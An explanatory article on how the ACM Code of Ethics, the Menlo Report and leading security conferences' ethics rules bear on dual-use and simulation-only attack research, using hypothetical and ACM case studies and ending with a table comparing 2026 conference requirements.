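# The ACM Code of Ethics in Dual-Use and Simulation-Only Security Research

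## The ACM Code of Ethics and the terms used in security research ethics

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the Code) sets out ethical principles for people who work in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest scientific and educational society in the field, adopted the present version in June 2018. Security researchers often cite it in papers that describe new attacks on computer systems. They develop attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do, but a published attack may also help criminals, so researchers need to explain why the work was worth doing. Some add that they ran the attack only in a simulator or on isolated machines, where it could not hurt anyone.

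How strongly the Code supports either defense depends partly on what kind of document it is, whom it binds and what happens to someone who violates it.

### Whom the Code binds and how it works

ACM had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States. It sponsors about 250 conferences and workshops a year. Crick (2026) gave these figures in *New role* on becoming the society's Secretary/Treasurer. Members agree to follow the Code each time they renew, as *Making a Positive Impact* explained in Communications of the ACM in December 2016, when the society published a first draft of the revised Code.

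In the preamble, ACM (2018) addresses the Code to all computing professionals, members or not, including students, instructors and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". A security researcher who has never joined ACM can therefore use the Code to assess a study, but has not promised to follow it. Wolf, in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, listed an "exploration of applying the Code to non-members" among the committee's continuing projects in the year to June 2024. Other societies have also adopted the Code. The International Federation for Information Processing was the latest at the time of Wolf's report.

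The Code has four sections. Section 1 contains general ethical principles, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. Section 2 covers professional responsibilities, such as competence, peer review and evaluating risks. Section 3 is for people in leadership roles, whether paid or voluntary, and section 4 deals with compliance. Each principle is a single sentence followed by a few paragraphs of guidance.

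The drafters deliberately worded nearly all of the principles as things a computing professional "should" do, because principles can conflict. Someone who "must" follow two conflicting principles will break the Code whatever they do, even when their choice is ethically justified. With "should", they can depart from one principle and explain why. *ACM Code of Ethics*, a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, counted 76 uses of "should" and three of "must" in the Code's third draft.

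When principles conflict, the preamble says that "the public good is the paramount consideration". The first draft, printed in Communications of the ACM, had called the public good only "a primary consideration".

Some people who commented on the drafts objected that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything, and that different societies disagree about what is good. The task force that wrote the Code partly agreed, but replied that a code for a worldwide audience needs a broad term and that people can share a general sense of good while differing over a particular case. This is a reasonable defense of the wording, but it gives little help in judging a difficult paper. Suppose a team publishes a way to open a popular electronic door lock. The team may argue that owners can now replace the lock, and a critic may argue that burglars will act first. Both appeal to the public good, but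 they disagree about the facts of how fast owners will react and whether burglars already knew the method.

The drafters did not expect the Code to settle such disagreements mechanically. The preamble contains the sentence "The Code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the ethics committee, repeated the point when ACM (2018) announced the new version that July. In an introduction to the printed Code, Gotterbarn and his co-chair Marty Wolf also warned that considering one principle alone often gives an incomplete answer. An author who writes only that a study "complies with the ACM Code" therefore tells a reviewer very little, because the reviewer needs to know which principles the author weighed and why one took priority over another.

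### Versions from 1966 to 2018

The 2018 article in *Communications of the ACM* dates the Code to 1992 and calls the 2018 revision its first update, which is true only of the document under its present title. The ACM Council, the society's governing body, adopted Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing on November 11, 1966. A Code of Professional Conduct followed in 1972, according to the society's 2018 announcement, published in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. ACM keeps both texts in its online archive of earlier versions, and elsewhere it gives 1966 as the year it introduced the Code.

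The 1992 text was still a large change. ACM (1992) set out 24 "imperatives" as statements of personal responsibility. According to the 2016 article, the society had until then treated its code mainly as a way to monitor members' behavior, and from 1992 it put more weight on teaching them to make ethical decisions. It also dropped rules about specific technologies, which were likely to go out of date. The 2018 revision kept the four-part structure.

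ACM's archive still marked the 2018 version as "Current" in November 2025. There is one sign that a revision may come. In the report for the year to June 2024, Wolf wrote that committee members stood ready to assist a "Presidential Task Force on the Code of Ethics", but did not describe what the task force would do. Anyone who cites the Code by principle number should also give the version's year.

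### Enforcement

Under the 1992 Code, the only penalty for a member who broke the rules was expulsion. The 2018 revision allows for degrees of violation and milder responses.

Under the procedures ACM had in place in August 2022, an individual files a complaint against a member of ACM or of one of its special interest groups, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation, and identifies the provisions at issue. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether to pursue it. The chair can also open a case without a complaint, or settle one early by offering the member a remedy. If the case proceeds, ACM's chief executive or appointees of the chief executive may interview those involved, review documents and consult experts. The chair then decides whether the member broke the Code and recommends a penalty.

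A member who rejects the outcome goes to a hearing before the Council. If the chair offers it and the member agrees, three Council members whom ACM selects at random hear the case instead. The Council must find that the violation more likely than not occurred, and at least three quarters of all its members must vote for the finding and the penalty. The lightest penalties are a letter of admonishment, counseling or community service. Heavier ones include a temporary ban from conferences, suspension, a ban on publishing with ACM, and expulsion.

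According to Wolf's report, ACM updated its enforcement policy in March 2024. Appeals used to go to ACM's president but now go to an Appeals Committee, whose decision is final. The person appealing has thirty days and must present new material or another substantive reason for a different result.

Communications of the ACM reported in March 2023 that ACM had received five to ten complaints a year under the Code since the 2018 revision, of which two to five were within its scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. ACM keeps most of these confidential and generally discloses findings only to people who need to know them.

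In one public case about research conduct, the ACM Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, set out the findings. Li had given a graduate student the names and scores of the reviewers of the student's paper. Li had also given reviewers comments drafted by the student, some of which they posted, and had pressed the student to publish after the student raised concerns about incorrect or falsified results. ACM barred Li from its publications until 2036, and the Council told the committee to make a public statement, which the committee would not normally do. Others received penalties after the same investigation, which the computer architecture group SIGARCH noted ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban.

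The Li case was about corrupted peer review, and no one had complained of a dangerous attack technique. Nor did anyone make such a complaint in the cases that ACM handles under its separate rules for publications. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 376 complaints from financial years 2017 to 2025, with violations found so far in 115. In 2025, 62 of the 82 new complaints concerned authorship, including plagiarism. ACM also describes ten anonymized cases, which involve problems such as copied text, hidden authors and padded citations.

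So an author who cites the Code to defend an attack paper has no public ruling to rely on, and neither does a reviewer who thinks the author has misread it. ACM may have decided such a case in private, but outsiders can't use a private decision as a precedent. In practice, reviewers and readers judge attack research against the Code using only its text.

### The Menlo Report

For guidance on a particular study, security researchers usually turn to *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012) rather than the ACM Code. The report adapts the ethics of medical research to research on information and communication technology. Kenneally and Dittrich led a working group that met over sixteen months with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, but the report does not represent the department's official position.

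Their starting point was the Belmont Report of 1979, a US statement of three principles for biomedical and behavioral research. The US government later turned its standards into regulations, known as the Common Rule, which require a review board to approve research on human subjects. Kenneally and Dittrich kept the three principles and added a fourth:

- Respect for Persons: people take part voluntarily and after giving informed consent. Researchers also respect people who are not the targets of the research but whom it affects.
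- Beneficence: researchers do not harm people. They assess risks and benefits systematically, and try to make the probable benefits as large, and the probable harms as small, as they can.
- Justice: researchers select subjects fairly and share out the burdens and benefits of the work equitably.
- Respect for Law and Public Interest: researchers check which laws apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

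The fourth principle was already implicit in Belmont. Kenneally and Dittrich thought it needed separate treatment because a single network study can fall under the laws of several countries, which may contradict each other, and because researchers often cannot easily tell whom the study will affect. For the same reason, they put a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone the research may affect and the harms and benefits to each, before the application of the principles. Their own list includes users, network owners, governments and society at large. It also includes malicious actors, because criminals read published research.

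The Department of Homeland Security took public comments on the Menlo Report and answered them in *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012). It has since archived the report without replacing it, and the 2012 report remains the usual reference in security research.

### How a professional code differs from a research framework

The Code covers a person's conduct throughout their working life, while the Menlo Report covers the design of a study. Li broke the Code by manipulating reviews, which was unrelated to how any experiment treated its subjects. The Code also applies to a company engineer who never does research and so has little use for the Menlo Report.

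The ACM Code and the Menlo Report also differ in enforcement. ACM can expel a member who violates the Code. Kenneally and Dittrich recommended no particular means of enforcing the Menlo Report's principles, but hoped that researchers, professional societies, publication committees and funders would apply them more consistently. Where the Common Rule applies, a review board can refuse to approve a study, but that power comes from the regulation, not the Menlo Report.

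The Menlo Report is probably more useful than the Code to someone writing about a specific attack, because it provides a method of listing the stakeholders and then working through consent, risks and benefits, fairness and law. The Code is more useful on duties that continue after the study, such as being honest about a system's limitations and repairing unintended harm. The two overlap considerably on harm, and an author can cite both, but still has to argue for a conclusion.

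### Basic terms

Research is dual-use if it can serve both defenders and people who intend harm. For example, a system administrator can run a password-guessing program to find employees with weak passwords, and a thief can run the same program to get into their accounts. The label describes what a technique can do, regardless of what its authors intend. It would apply to a large part of security research, and it does not mean that the research is wrong.

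In a simulation-only study, researchers run attacks only against simulated, emulated or isolated targets, never against systems in real use. For example, a team might build a software model of an electricity substation, release malicious code into the model and record which switches open. If the team then tried the code on a working substation, even with the owner's permission, the study would no longer be simulation-only.

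An institutional review board (IRB) is a university or hospital committee that reviews research on human subjects. An IRB would normally review a plan to send fake phishing emails to a university's staff to see who clicks, because the researchers would be interacting with people and collecting data about them. The Common Rule, as quoted by Kenneally and Dittrich, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. The substation study uses a software model and involves no such person, so an IRB may well reply that it has nothing to review.

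That reply means only that the study lies outside the board's remit. The board has not judged whether the study could hurt anyone. Kenneally and Dittrich addressed this problem in 2012, arguing that reviewers should consider whether an activity could harm humans, not only whether it involves human subjects. Their examples of things that can harm people even when a study has no human subjects include implanted medical devices and the controllers that run critical infrastructure.

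An ethics statement is the part of a paper in which authors explain the ethical issues and how they dealt with them. A short one might read: "We tested the attack on locks that we bought ourselves. We told the manufacturer four months before submission, and we have left the working code out of the public release." This gives a reviewer three specific decisions to check or question, unlike a statement that the authors "followed all ethical guidelines."

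### Harm from the experiment and harm from publication

Attack research can hurt people at two stages. Harm from the experiment happens while researchers carry out the work. A scan of the internet might crash an old device in a hospital, or malicious code might escape from a test network. Harm from publication happens later, when other people use the findings, code or data. A criminal might read the paper on door locks, build the tool and break into houses.

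Kenneally and Dittrich recognized that publication can cause harm when they included malicious actors among the stakeholders. They wrote that details of a vulnerability can serve as a "blueprint" for widespread harm, and that the damage can outweigh the benefits the researchers intended.

A study can carry a high risk of one kind of harm and little risk of the other. A team that scans millions of live machines to count how many still run an outdated program may disrupt some of them, but the percentage it publishes is of little use to an attacker. A team that develops an attack on a pacemaker using only a copy of the device's software on a laptop puts no patient at risk during the work. If the team publishes the code and it also works on real pacemakers, patients may be at risk for as long as the devices stay in use.

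Researchers also have more control over harm during an experiment, when they can watch what happens, stop if something goes wrong and often repair the damage. After publication, any harm depends on what someone else decides to do, and the researchers cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. A criminal who misuses the research bears most of the blame, but Kenneally and Dittrich still expected researchers to understand such misuse and to avoid or minimize it.

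The boundary between harm from the experiment and harm from publication is not perfectly sharp. If a thief steals attack code from a laboratory before the paper appears, the victims suffer much as they would after publication. This still counts as harm from the experiment, because the theft happens during the research and the laboratory's own security could have prevented it. A conference talk or a draft posted online counts as publication even if no journal has accepted the work.

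The measures that reduce the two harms are mostly different too. Isolating the test machines protects people while the experiment runs. Warning the manufacturer, delaying the paper or withholding code protects them afterwards. When an ethics statement mentions only the isolated machines, a reviewer should ask what the authors expect to happen after publication.

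## What the Code asks of researchers who build attacks

Nine of the Code's 25 principles bear directly on research that builds attacks. Running an experiment on isolated machines satisfies some of them almost automatically but has little bearing on others. The pacemaker team described earlier, which works only with a copy of the device's software on a laptop, is a convenient test case.

### Benefit and harm

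Under Principle 1.1 of the Code, computing professionals should contribute to society and human well-being, and consider whether people will use the results of their work "in socially responsible ways". Attack papers usually claim that defenders will learn something. To meet the principle, an author needs to name those defenders and say what they can do. If the attack is on a pacemaker, for example, the manufacturer can fix the software, or hospitals can switch off the wireless link until it does. A claim that the work "raises awareness" is weaker because it doesn't identify anyone who can act.

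The principle sets no minimum benefit, but under it, the less advantaged should get more attention and priority when the interests of several groups conflict. According to a Communications of the ACM article on the second draft, the drafters took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. The pacemaker team might therefore give extra weight to patients who live far from a clinic and would wait longest for an update.

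Principle 1.2, avoid harm, matters most to attack research. ACM defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples include unjustified injury, disclosure of information, and damage to property or reputation. People who cause harm unintentionally must undo or mitigate it as far as they can. When harm is "an intentional part of the system", the people responsible must make sure it is ethically justified. In both cases, they must minimize all harm.

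The rule on intended harm grew out of complaints from commenters that the draft principle condemned military and police systems that exist partly to cause harm. The article on the second draft gave self-defense and just war as examples of harm that may be ethical, and an article in Communications of the ACM reported that the third draft separated intended from unintended harm more sharply. Neither article discussed researchers who build an attack to show that a weakness exists.

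Principle 1.2 also creates duties that apply before any harm occurs. Researchers should carefully consider everyone their decisions could affect, follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and report signs of risk. A team that found a flaw in a pacemaker and told no one would fail the duty to report, even if its experiment injured nobody. The Code does not specify how soon to report or how much to reveal, and ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm.

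### Attacks that only other people will use

If the pacemaker team publishes its attack and a criminal later uses it, the Code does not settle whether the harm is unintended. The team did not want the attack to be used this way, so the rule on unintended harm seems to apply. But the team wrote the program to make a pacemaker malfunction, so the malfunction also looks like an intentional part of the system.

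The rule on unintended harm mainly requires the team to repair the damage afterwards, whereas the rule on intended harm requires it to justify the attack from the start.

Two of ACM's fictional cases support the stricter reading. In ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons, a defense contractor called Q Industries makes vehicles that military and police customers use to monitor crowds and that can respond with tear gas. ACM applies the rule on intended harm to the contractor and condemns "the harm made possible here", which includes harm that customers would inflict. The other case, discussed below, concerns a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Its creators have to justify the harm because they designed the worm to cause it, and this duty already applies while the worm is a prototype.

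Neither case is quite like a research paper, because Q's customers want to use force and the worm's creators may release it themselves, whereas the pacemaker team hopes that nobody will run its attack on a patient. Still, the wording of 1.2 ties intention to the system, and a program written to stop a pacemaker has a harmful function whatever the team hopes. The team would be wise to satisfy both rules by justifying the decision to build the attack and limiting what others can do with it. If it wrote a program that only detected the flaw, the rule on unintended harm would probably be enough.

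In *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) tried to work out how much blame developers should share when their software is misused. Wolf and Miller had both helped to write the Code. They and Grodzinsky extended a method by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who works backwards from a harm and assigns responsibility to everyone whose actions contributed. Floridi stops at the things those people started with, such as existing software. In the extended method, responsibility can sometimes pass back to the people who wrote that software.

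How much responsibility developers bear for misuse of their software depends on five features: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developers control or know about future users, and whether the software is general or specialized. Someone who writes a device driver would normally bear little responsibility for misuse, because all kinds of programs depend on drivers. Responsibility increases with risk, just as a supplier of material for nuclear weapons bears more responsibility than a supplier of lumber.

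By most of these features, the pacemaker team would share responsibility for misuse. Its code is specialized and dangerous, and anyone could use it after a public release. Closeness to the hardware might reduce the team's responsibility, since the attack may consist of very low-level code. But Wolf and colleagues excuse low-level software partly because it is generic, and this attack isn't.

Many developers would resist that conclusion. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions about harm in ethical guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to answer them. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later addressed responsibility for AI software specifically.

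### Honesty, existing rules and access

Under principle 1.3, a researcher should disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties". The third draft mentioned only limitations and problems, and did not specify who should be told. The final wording suits attack research better because the pacemaker team has to be open about what its attack can do, but can give the manufacturer details that it leaves out of the paper.

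Honesty about limitations matters especially when the target is simulated. If a simulated pacemaker lacks the real device's radio, the paper should say so and should not claim that the attack "works on pacemakers". Exaggerating the attack could frighten patients needlessly, while playing it down leaves reviewers unable to judge the risk. The Code gives no standard for how much detail is enough.

Principle 2.3 requires researchers to follow existing rules, including laws and their own organization's policies, unless they have a compelling ethical justification for not doing so. Even an isolated experiment can break a rule, for example if it involves reverse engineering software whose license forbids it. To meet the principle, an author should identify the rules that applied and explain any decision to break one. ACM adds that people should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels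 before violating it, and must accept responsibility if they do violate it.

ACM applies that last condition strictly in the weapons case. Several engineers resign from Q and plan to speak publicly about its products, in breach of their confidentiality agreements, and Q sues them. ACM concludes that the engineers were right to speak out and that the lawsuit was justified. A researcher who breaks a license for a good reason shouldn't expect the Code to protect them from the consequences.

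Principle 2.8 is the easiest for an isolated experiment to satisfy. It allows researchers to access other people's systems, software or data only if they reasonably believe they are authorized, or have a compelling belief that access serves the public good. Being able to reach a system over the internet does not amount to authorization. In exceptional circumstances, computing professionals may enter a malicious system without permission to disrupt it, but they must take extraordinary precautions. A team that attacks its own laptop avoids these difficulties unless, for example, its simulator replays messages recorded from real patients' pacemakers, because 2.8 covers data as well as machines.

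### Risk and predictable misuse

Isolating an experiment does much less to satisfy the principles on risk and misuse, which also cover harm from publication. Under principle 2.5, computing professionals should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks, and must report anything that might create a major risk. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often while it is in use, or not deploy it.

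The pacemaker team could meet Principle 2.5 by explaining which models have the flaw, what equipment an attacker would need, how badly the attack could injure a patient, and how confident the team is in each answer. The laptop experiment might supply some of the evidence, but its safety would not help answer any of these questions.

For machine learning systems, the principle requires "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks. ACM does not define the phrase, but its cases include two companies that took too little care. Blocker Plus makes an internet filter for schools and libraries and trains it partly on feedback from users. Activist groups submit misleading feedback until the filter blocks pages about subjects such as vaccination and climate change. ACM faults the company under 2.5, and under 2.9 for failing to protect the filter against deliberate misuse. In the weapons case,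 Q adds facial recognition to its vehicles without accounting for the risk that customers might use the technology to suppress free speech. So extraordinary care includes thinking about how people might abuse a system, as well as how it might fail by accident.

"Medical Implant Risk Analysis" is the ACM case most like an attack paper. At a security conference, an independent researcher demonstrates that a nearby device can alter the commands sent to an implanted heart monitor and force it to reset. After consulting the manufacturer's technical leaders, the researcher concludes that the risk of harm is negligible because the implant can do so little. ACM praises the manufacturer for welcoming outside scrutiny, but finds too little evidence to determine how serious the risk from the implant's design is. It does not assess the researcher's conduct, so the case offers no guidance on whether to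 demonstrate an attack in public or wait for a repair.

Principle 2.9 is to design and implement systems that are secure and that people can use securely. The drafters added it in 2018 because hacking was a growing problem. It ends with the advice that where misuse or harm is "predictable or unavoidable", "the best option may be to not implement the system." Critics of an attack paper can easily use this advice against the paper.

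This sentence is about systems, and it does not obviously cover a research prototype. Most of the guidance around it concerns products and services in use, which their developers should monitor and patch. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) likewise interpreted the Code as urging companies not to market some products. If the advice applied strictly to every prototype, it would rule out much attack research, because criminals can be expected to misuse a working attack. That would fit badly with principle 2.7, under which computing professionals should help the public understand the vulnerabilities of computer systems.

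However, the Code's advice is to not "implement" the system, which covers more than deploying or selling it. Principle 3.1 lists research, implementation and deployment as separate tasks, so implementing a system seems to mean building it. A criminal can also run a published prototype before anyone turns it into a product.

The most sensible reading, supported by the words "may be", is that the advice extends to prototypes as an option to consider, not as a ban. The pacemaker team should ask whether it could prove its point without a complete attack. It might show that the software accepts a forged command that changes nothing, without writing the command that stops the pacing. If the manufacturer would ignore anything less than a full attack, the team has a reason to build one, but it needs a separate reason to publish it.

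### The public good and infrastructure

Principle 3.1 is to ensure that the public good is the central concern in all professional computing work. ACM explicitly includes research and testing, so the principle covers a test on a laptop. It appears in the section for leaders, but that section addresses every computing professional and defines a leader as anyone with influence, managerial duties or educational responsibilities. A professor who supervises a student's attack research is therefore a leader.

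A team could meet 3.1 by showing that it discussed the public good when it chose its target, before it wrote the attack, and when it decided what to keep or destroy. A general statement added on the day of submission would be much less convincing. The principle does not specify what the team should conclude.

Under principle 3.7, people should take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure. It mainly concerns the organizations that develop such systems, which should monitor how much society depends on them. Attack researchers rarely have that role, but principle 1.2 refers anyone "involved with pervasive or infrastructure systems" to 3.7, and a team that attacks power station controllers is arguably involved with such systems. At a minimum, the team should find out how many people rely on the equipment and how long a repair would take. In the medical implant case,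 the weakness comes from a value fixed inside the device that would be difficult to change. If no suitable standards of care exist for such systems, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone develops them.

### The CARE method

Several principles usually apply to the same study, so ACM suggests a four-step method for working through them, which it calls CARE:

- Consider who is involved, how the decision affects them and what else you need to know.
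- Analyze whose rights are at stake, and which technical facts and principles matter most.
- Review the responsibilities and policies that limit your choices, and look for other possible actions.
- Evaluate whether the action is justified given its effect on everyone, and how it might guide similar decisions in future.

ACM demonstrates the method on two fictional cases in the printed Code. In "Malware Disruption", a hosting company called Rogue Services promises to keep its clients online "no matter what". Some clients are ordinary shops, but most deal in malware and spam. Rogue ignores requests to act against the malicious ones, and its country's laws are too weak to stop it. Security companies and government organizations then create a prototype worm to enter Rogue's network and destroy the malicious services. They have not yet decided whether to release it.

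In the Consider step, ACM identifies three affected groups: the malware's victims, the honest shops that Rogue hosts, and the people who depend on those shops. The worm might damage the shops, escape to other networks, or fail and alert the criminals. ACM also asks whether the shops understood the risks of sharing a host with criminals. In the Analyze step, it weighs the rights of the malware's victims against the shops' rights to their data, and selects Principles 1.2 and 2.8 as the most relevant. In the Review step, it attributes the lack of safer options to Rogue's refusal to cooperate and to weak laws.

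In the Evaluate step, ACM finds the worm's purpose consistent with 1.1, and finds that attacking known malware shows the compelling belief in the public good that 2.8 requires. But the worm's developers must confine it to Rogue's systems and take more precautions to protect the shops' data. They should turn to malicious methods only when other approaches have failed.

The *Case Study* on ACM's website continues the story. The team releases the worm, which takes Rogue offline. Spam falls immediately and no other provider reports damage, but the worm destroys much of the data Rogue stored and harms all of its clients. ACM still finds the purpose justified, but concedes that a better solution would have protected the shops among those clients.

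The Review step omits the option of asking Rogue's internet provider to disconnect it. ACM notes that the case resembles a real incident in November 2008 involving McColo, a hosting company responsible for a great deal of spam and malware. McColo's internet provider cut its connection, which disrupted several of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers) without any worm. A reviewer of a real proposal should raise this option, because a worm is a last resort only if the team has already tried milder measures.

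"Linking Public Data Sets" is about releasing risky research code, though it has no attacker. Quinn, a member of a medical research team, builds a tool that links anonymized genetic tests, anonymized diagnoses and public social media posts. An ethics review board has approved the study because all the data are anonymous or public and the users opted in. Quinn then finds a bug that wrongly merges some people's records, and proposes publishing the source code so that other experts can look for more bugs.

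ACM first considers the people in the data sets, whom someone might identify by combining the linked records with other information. It cites 1.2 and the privacy principle, 1.6, and notes that people who opted in could not have expected this use of their data. In the Review step, ACM advises the team to return to the board, whose members may not realize that releasing the code is practically the same as releasing the merged data. It also suggests giving the code only to people who request it and accept restrictions. It concludes that a public release "would be inadvisable". It approves of Quinn's wish for peer review, but recommends a more discreet form.

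Approval of Quinn's study did not settle whether to publish its code. Researchers who build attacks likewise need to examine the release of their code separately from the experiment. The parallel is imperfect, because Quinn's team owes duties to the people whose data it holds, while an attack on a pacemaker's software may involve no personal data.

The CARE questions in the printed Code are mostly in the past tense, which suits decisions already made. *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021), from the ACM Committee on Professional Ethics, is a version for planning ahead. Its users compare several courses of action, predict how people will react, decide how to limit unavoidable harm, and monitor the results. If they think of a new alternative during the Review step, they return to Consider. For an attack paper, predictable reactions would include criminals copying the method.

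In their ACM talk *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) warned against "framing out", which means focusing so narrowly on part of a problem that one overlooks the people outside it. A stakeholder analysis that covers only harm from the experiment has this fault.

### What the Code leaves to judgment

CARE helps an author organize an argument, but two careful people can complete all four steps and still disagree. The Code has no test for dual-use research and no rule on whether running an attack only on isolated machines removes the ethical problem. It also doesn't rank its principles, apart from putting the public good first. According to the article on the second draft, the general principles in section 1 should also carry special weight. This seldom helps with attack research, where the conflict is often within section 1, between the benefit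 to society in 1.1 and the harm in 1.2.

The drafters left these matters open on purpose. Besides the complaint about "the public good" described earlier, Communications of the ACM reported many requests for precise definitions of terms such as "harm". The task force refused because social values change, and because principle 2.2 already calls for computing professionals to develop the skill to interpret such terms. Others wanted specific rules on cybersecurity and AI. The task force replied that people could derive these from the general principles, and that ACM could revise supporting materials more easily than the Code. It later turned down a proposal to include a full cybersecurity standard, which it thought belonged in a separate document. ACM had taken a similar position in the 1992 version, recommending thoughtful consideration of fundamental principles over "reliance on detailed regulations".

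Security researchers had already complained about this approach. *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich, 2009) argued that professional codes and IRBs fail to give "detailed actionable guidance" because they lack technical expertise in security and the field lacks shared values. It cited the network researcher Mark Allman's argument that one conference reviewer could find a study acceptable under 2.3, the principle on obeying rules, while another could reject it under 1.1 and 2.8. *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice* (Macnish and van der Ham) also found shortfalls in how institutions govern the ethics of security research.

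The 2018 revision only partly addresses Allman's point. The 1992 version of principle 2.8 allowed access only with authorization, while the current version makes an exception for the public good. A reviewer can no longer reject a study under 2.8 merely because the researchers lacked permission, but has to decide whether the public good compelled them to act. The pacemaker team could also cite 1.1 and 2.7 in favor of publishing, and a critic could cite 1.2 and 2.9 against it.

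The Code alone will not resolve such a dispute, as its critics say, but a more specialized framework may not either. Dittrich and colleagues proposed a method for judging risks and benefits in security research and applied it to many of the 25 cases they reviewed. They stated that it identifies the ethical issues a study raises but does not determine whether the study is ethical. Lee (2026) observed in *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation* that technologists often find the lack of an algorithm for ethics frustrating, but still called the Code one of the clearest in computing and used it to assess AI coding tools.

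A better criticism is that ACM has not supplied enough examples for this field. The task force relied on supporting materials to offset the Code's generality, yet none of the five cases in the printed Code assesses a researcher's decision to publish an attack. Authors who remain unsure can ask ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics, whose responsibilities include interpreting the Code and answering queries from members and industry professionals, according to its *FY24 COPE Committee Report*.

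## What conferences require of authors

A conference can influence authors more directly than ACM can, because its program committee, the researchers who review submissions, can reject their papers. The leading security conferences have their own ethics rules. Of the six compared below, only one mentions the Code in its 2026 call for papers, and it does not present the Code as guidance on research.

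### Finding the rules for a submission

Authors should start with the call for papers, which lists what to submit and when. They need the current version because organizers often change the rules between years and sometimes within a year. For example, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) had two submission deadlines for its 2026 meeting, and the organizers warned in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* that they had updated the call since the first deadline.

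Some of a conference's ethics rules may be in another document. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) covers research ethics in one paragraph and refers authors to USENIX Security's policy for details. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* credits IEEE S&P for its 2027 guidelines.

A workshop may have stricter ethics requirements than its host conference. LM SHIELD, a workshop at the 2026 ACM Asia Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ASIACCS), required an ethics section in every paper, although the main conference did not.

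For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX also required authors to attest on the submission form that they believed both their research and their plans for after publication were ethical. The ethics section is titled "Ethical Considerations" at USENIX Security and CCS but "Ethics considerations" at IEEE S&P. The USENIX chairs could reject a paper without review if that section had the wrong title.

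### Why conferences wrote ethics rules

Two controversial studies did much to bring about the rules. The Encore study, published in 2015, measured internet censorship by making the browsers of visitors to ordinary websites request pages that a government might block. Critics feared for users in countries with repressive governments. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without their consent. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 symposium, and the Linux developers objected.

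The main complaint in both cases was about harm from the experiment to people who had not agreed to take part. The rules that followed also cover harm from publication.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced how this happened at four leading conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They analyzed 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025, along with review forms and messages from conference chairs. They also interviewed ten researchers who had chaired a program committee, an ethics committee or a conference track, and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students.

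USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with one sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Nine interviewees mentioned the hypocrite commits paper when explaining the growing attention to ethics, though one senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" and pointed to rising ethical sensitivity across society. The conferences' growth also contributed to this attention. Program committees once met in a single room and discussed every submission, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020.

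An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers flag. One or two of its members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. CCS has no central committee and gives this job to the chairs of its subject tracks.

Interviewees saw two weaknesses in this system. The committee becomes involved only after the research is finished, so it cannot prevent a harmful experiment, and reviewers who concentrate on the technical content may not flag a paper at all. They may be especially likely to miss a paper that stresses its use of a simulator, since the research has no obvious victims.

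### The 2026 requirements compared

The table covers those four conferences and two others, IEEE Euro S&P and ACM ASIACCS. The rules for these two are in each conference's *Call for Papers*. The NDSS column follows the call for the February 2026 meeting.

| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE Euro S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM ASIACCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled section | Every paper, up to one page | Every paper, but it may say "None" | No; authors discuss harms in the body | If the paper raises ethical concerns | Optional | No |
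| Stakeholder analysis | Yes, or a justified alternative | No | No | Through the USENIX policy | No | No |
| Harms and benefits | Harms to each stakeholder; weighing them against benefits is one option | No general rule | Harms of doing and of publishing the research | Balance of risks and benefits | Harms of doing and of publishing the research | Ethical and legal concerns, with no set method |
| Mitigations | Steps taken, and harms that remain | For human subjects, personal data and vulnerabilities | Authors must address the harms | Steps taken to minimize harm | Authors must address the harms | Evidence of thorough consideration |
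| Dual-use | Authors should consider good and bad uses | No specific rule | Only as harm from publication | Through the USENIX policy | Only as harm from publication | Authors should discuss critical vulnerabilities and exploits |
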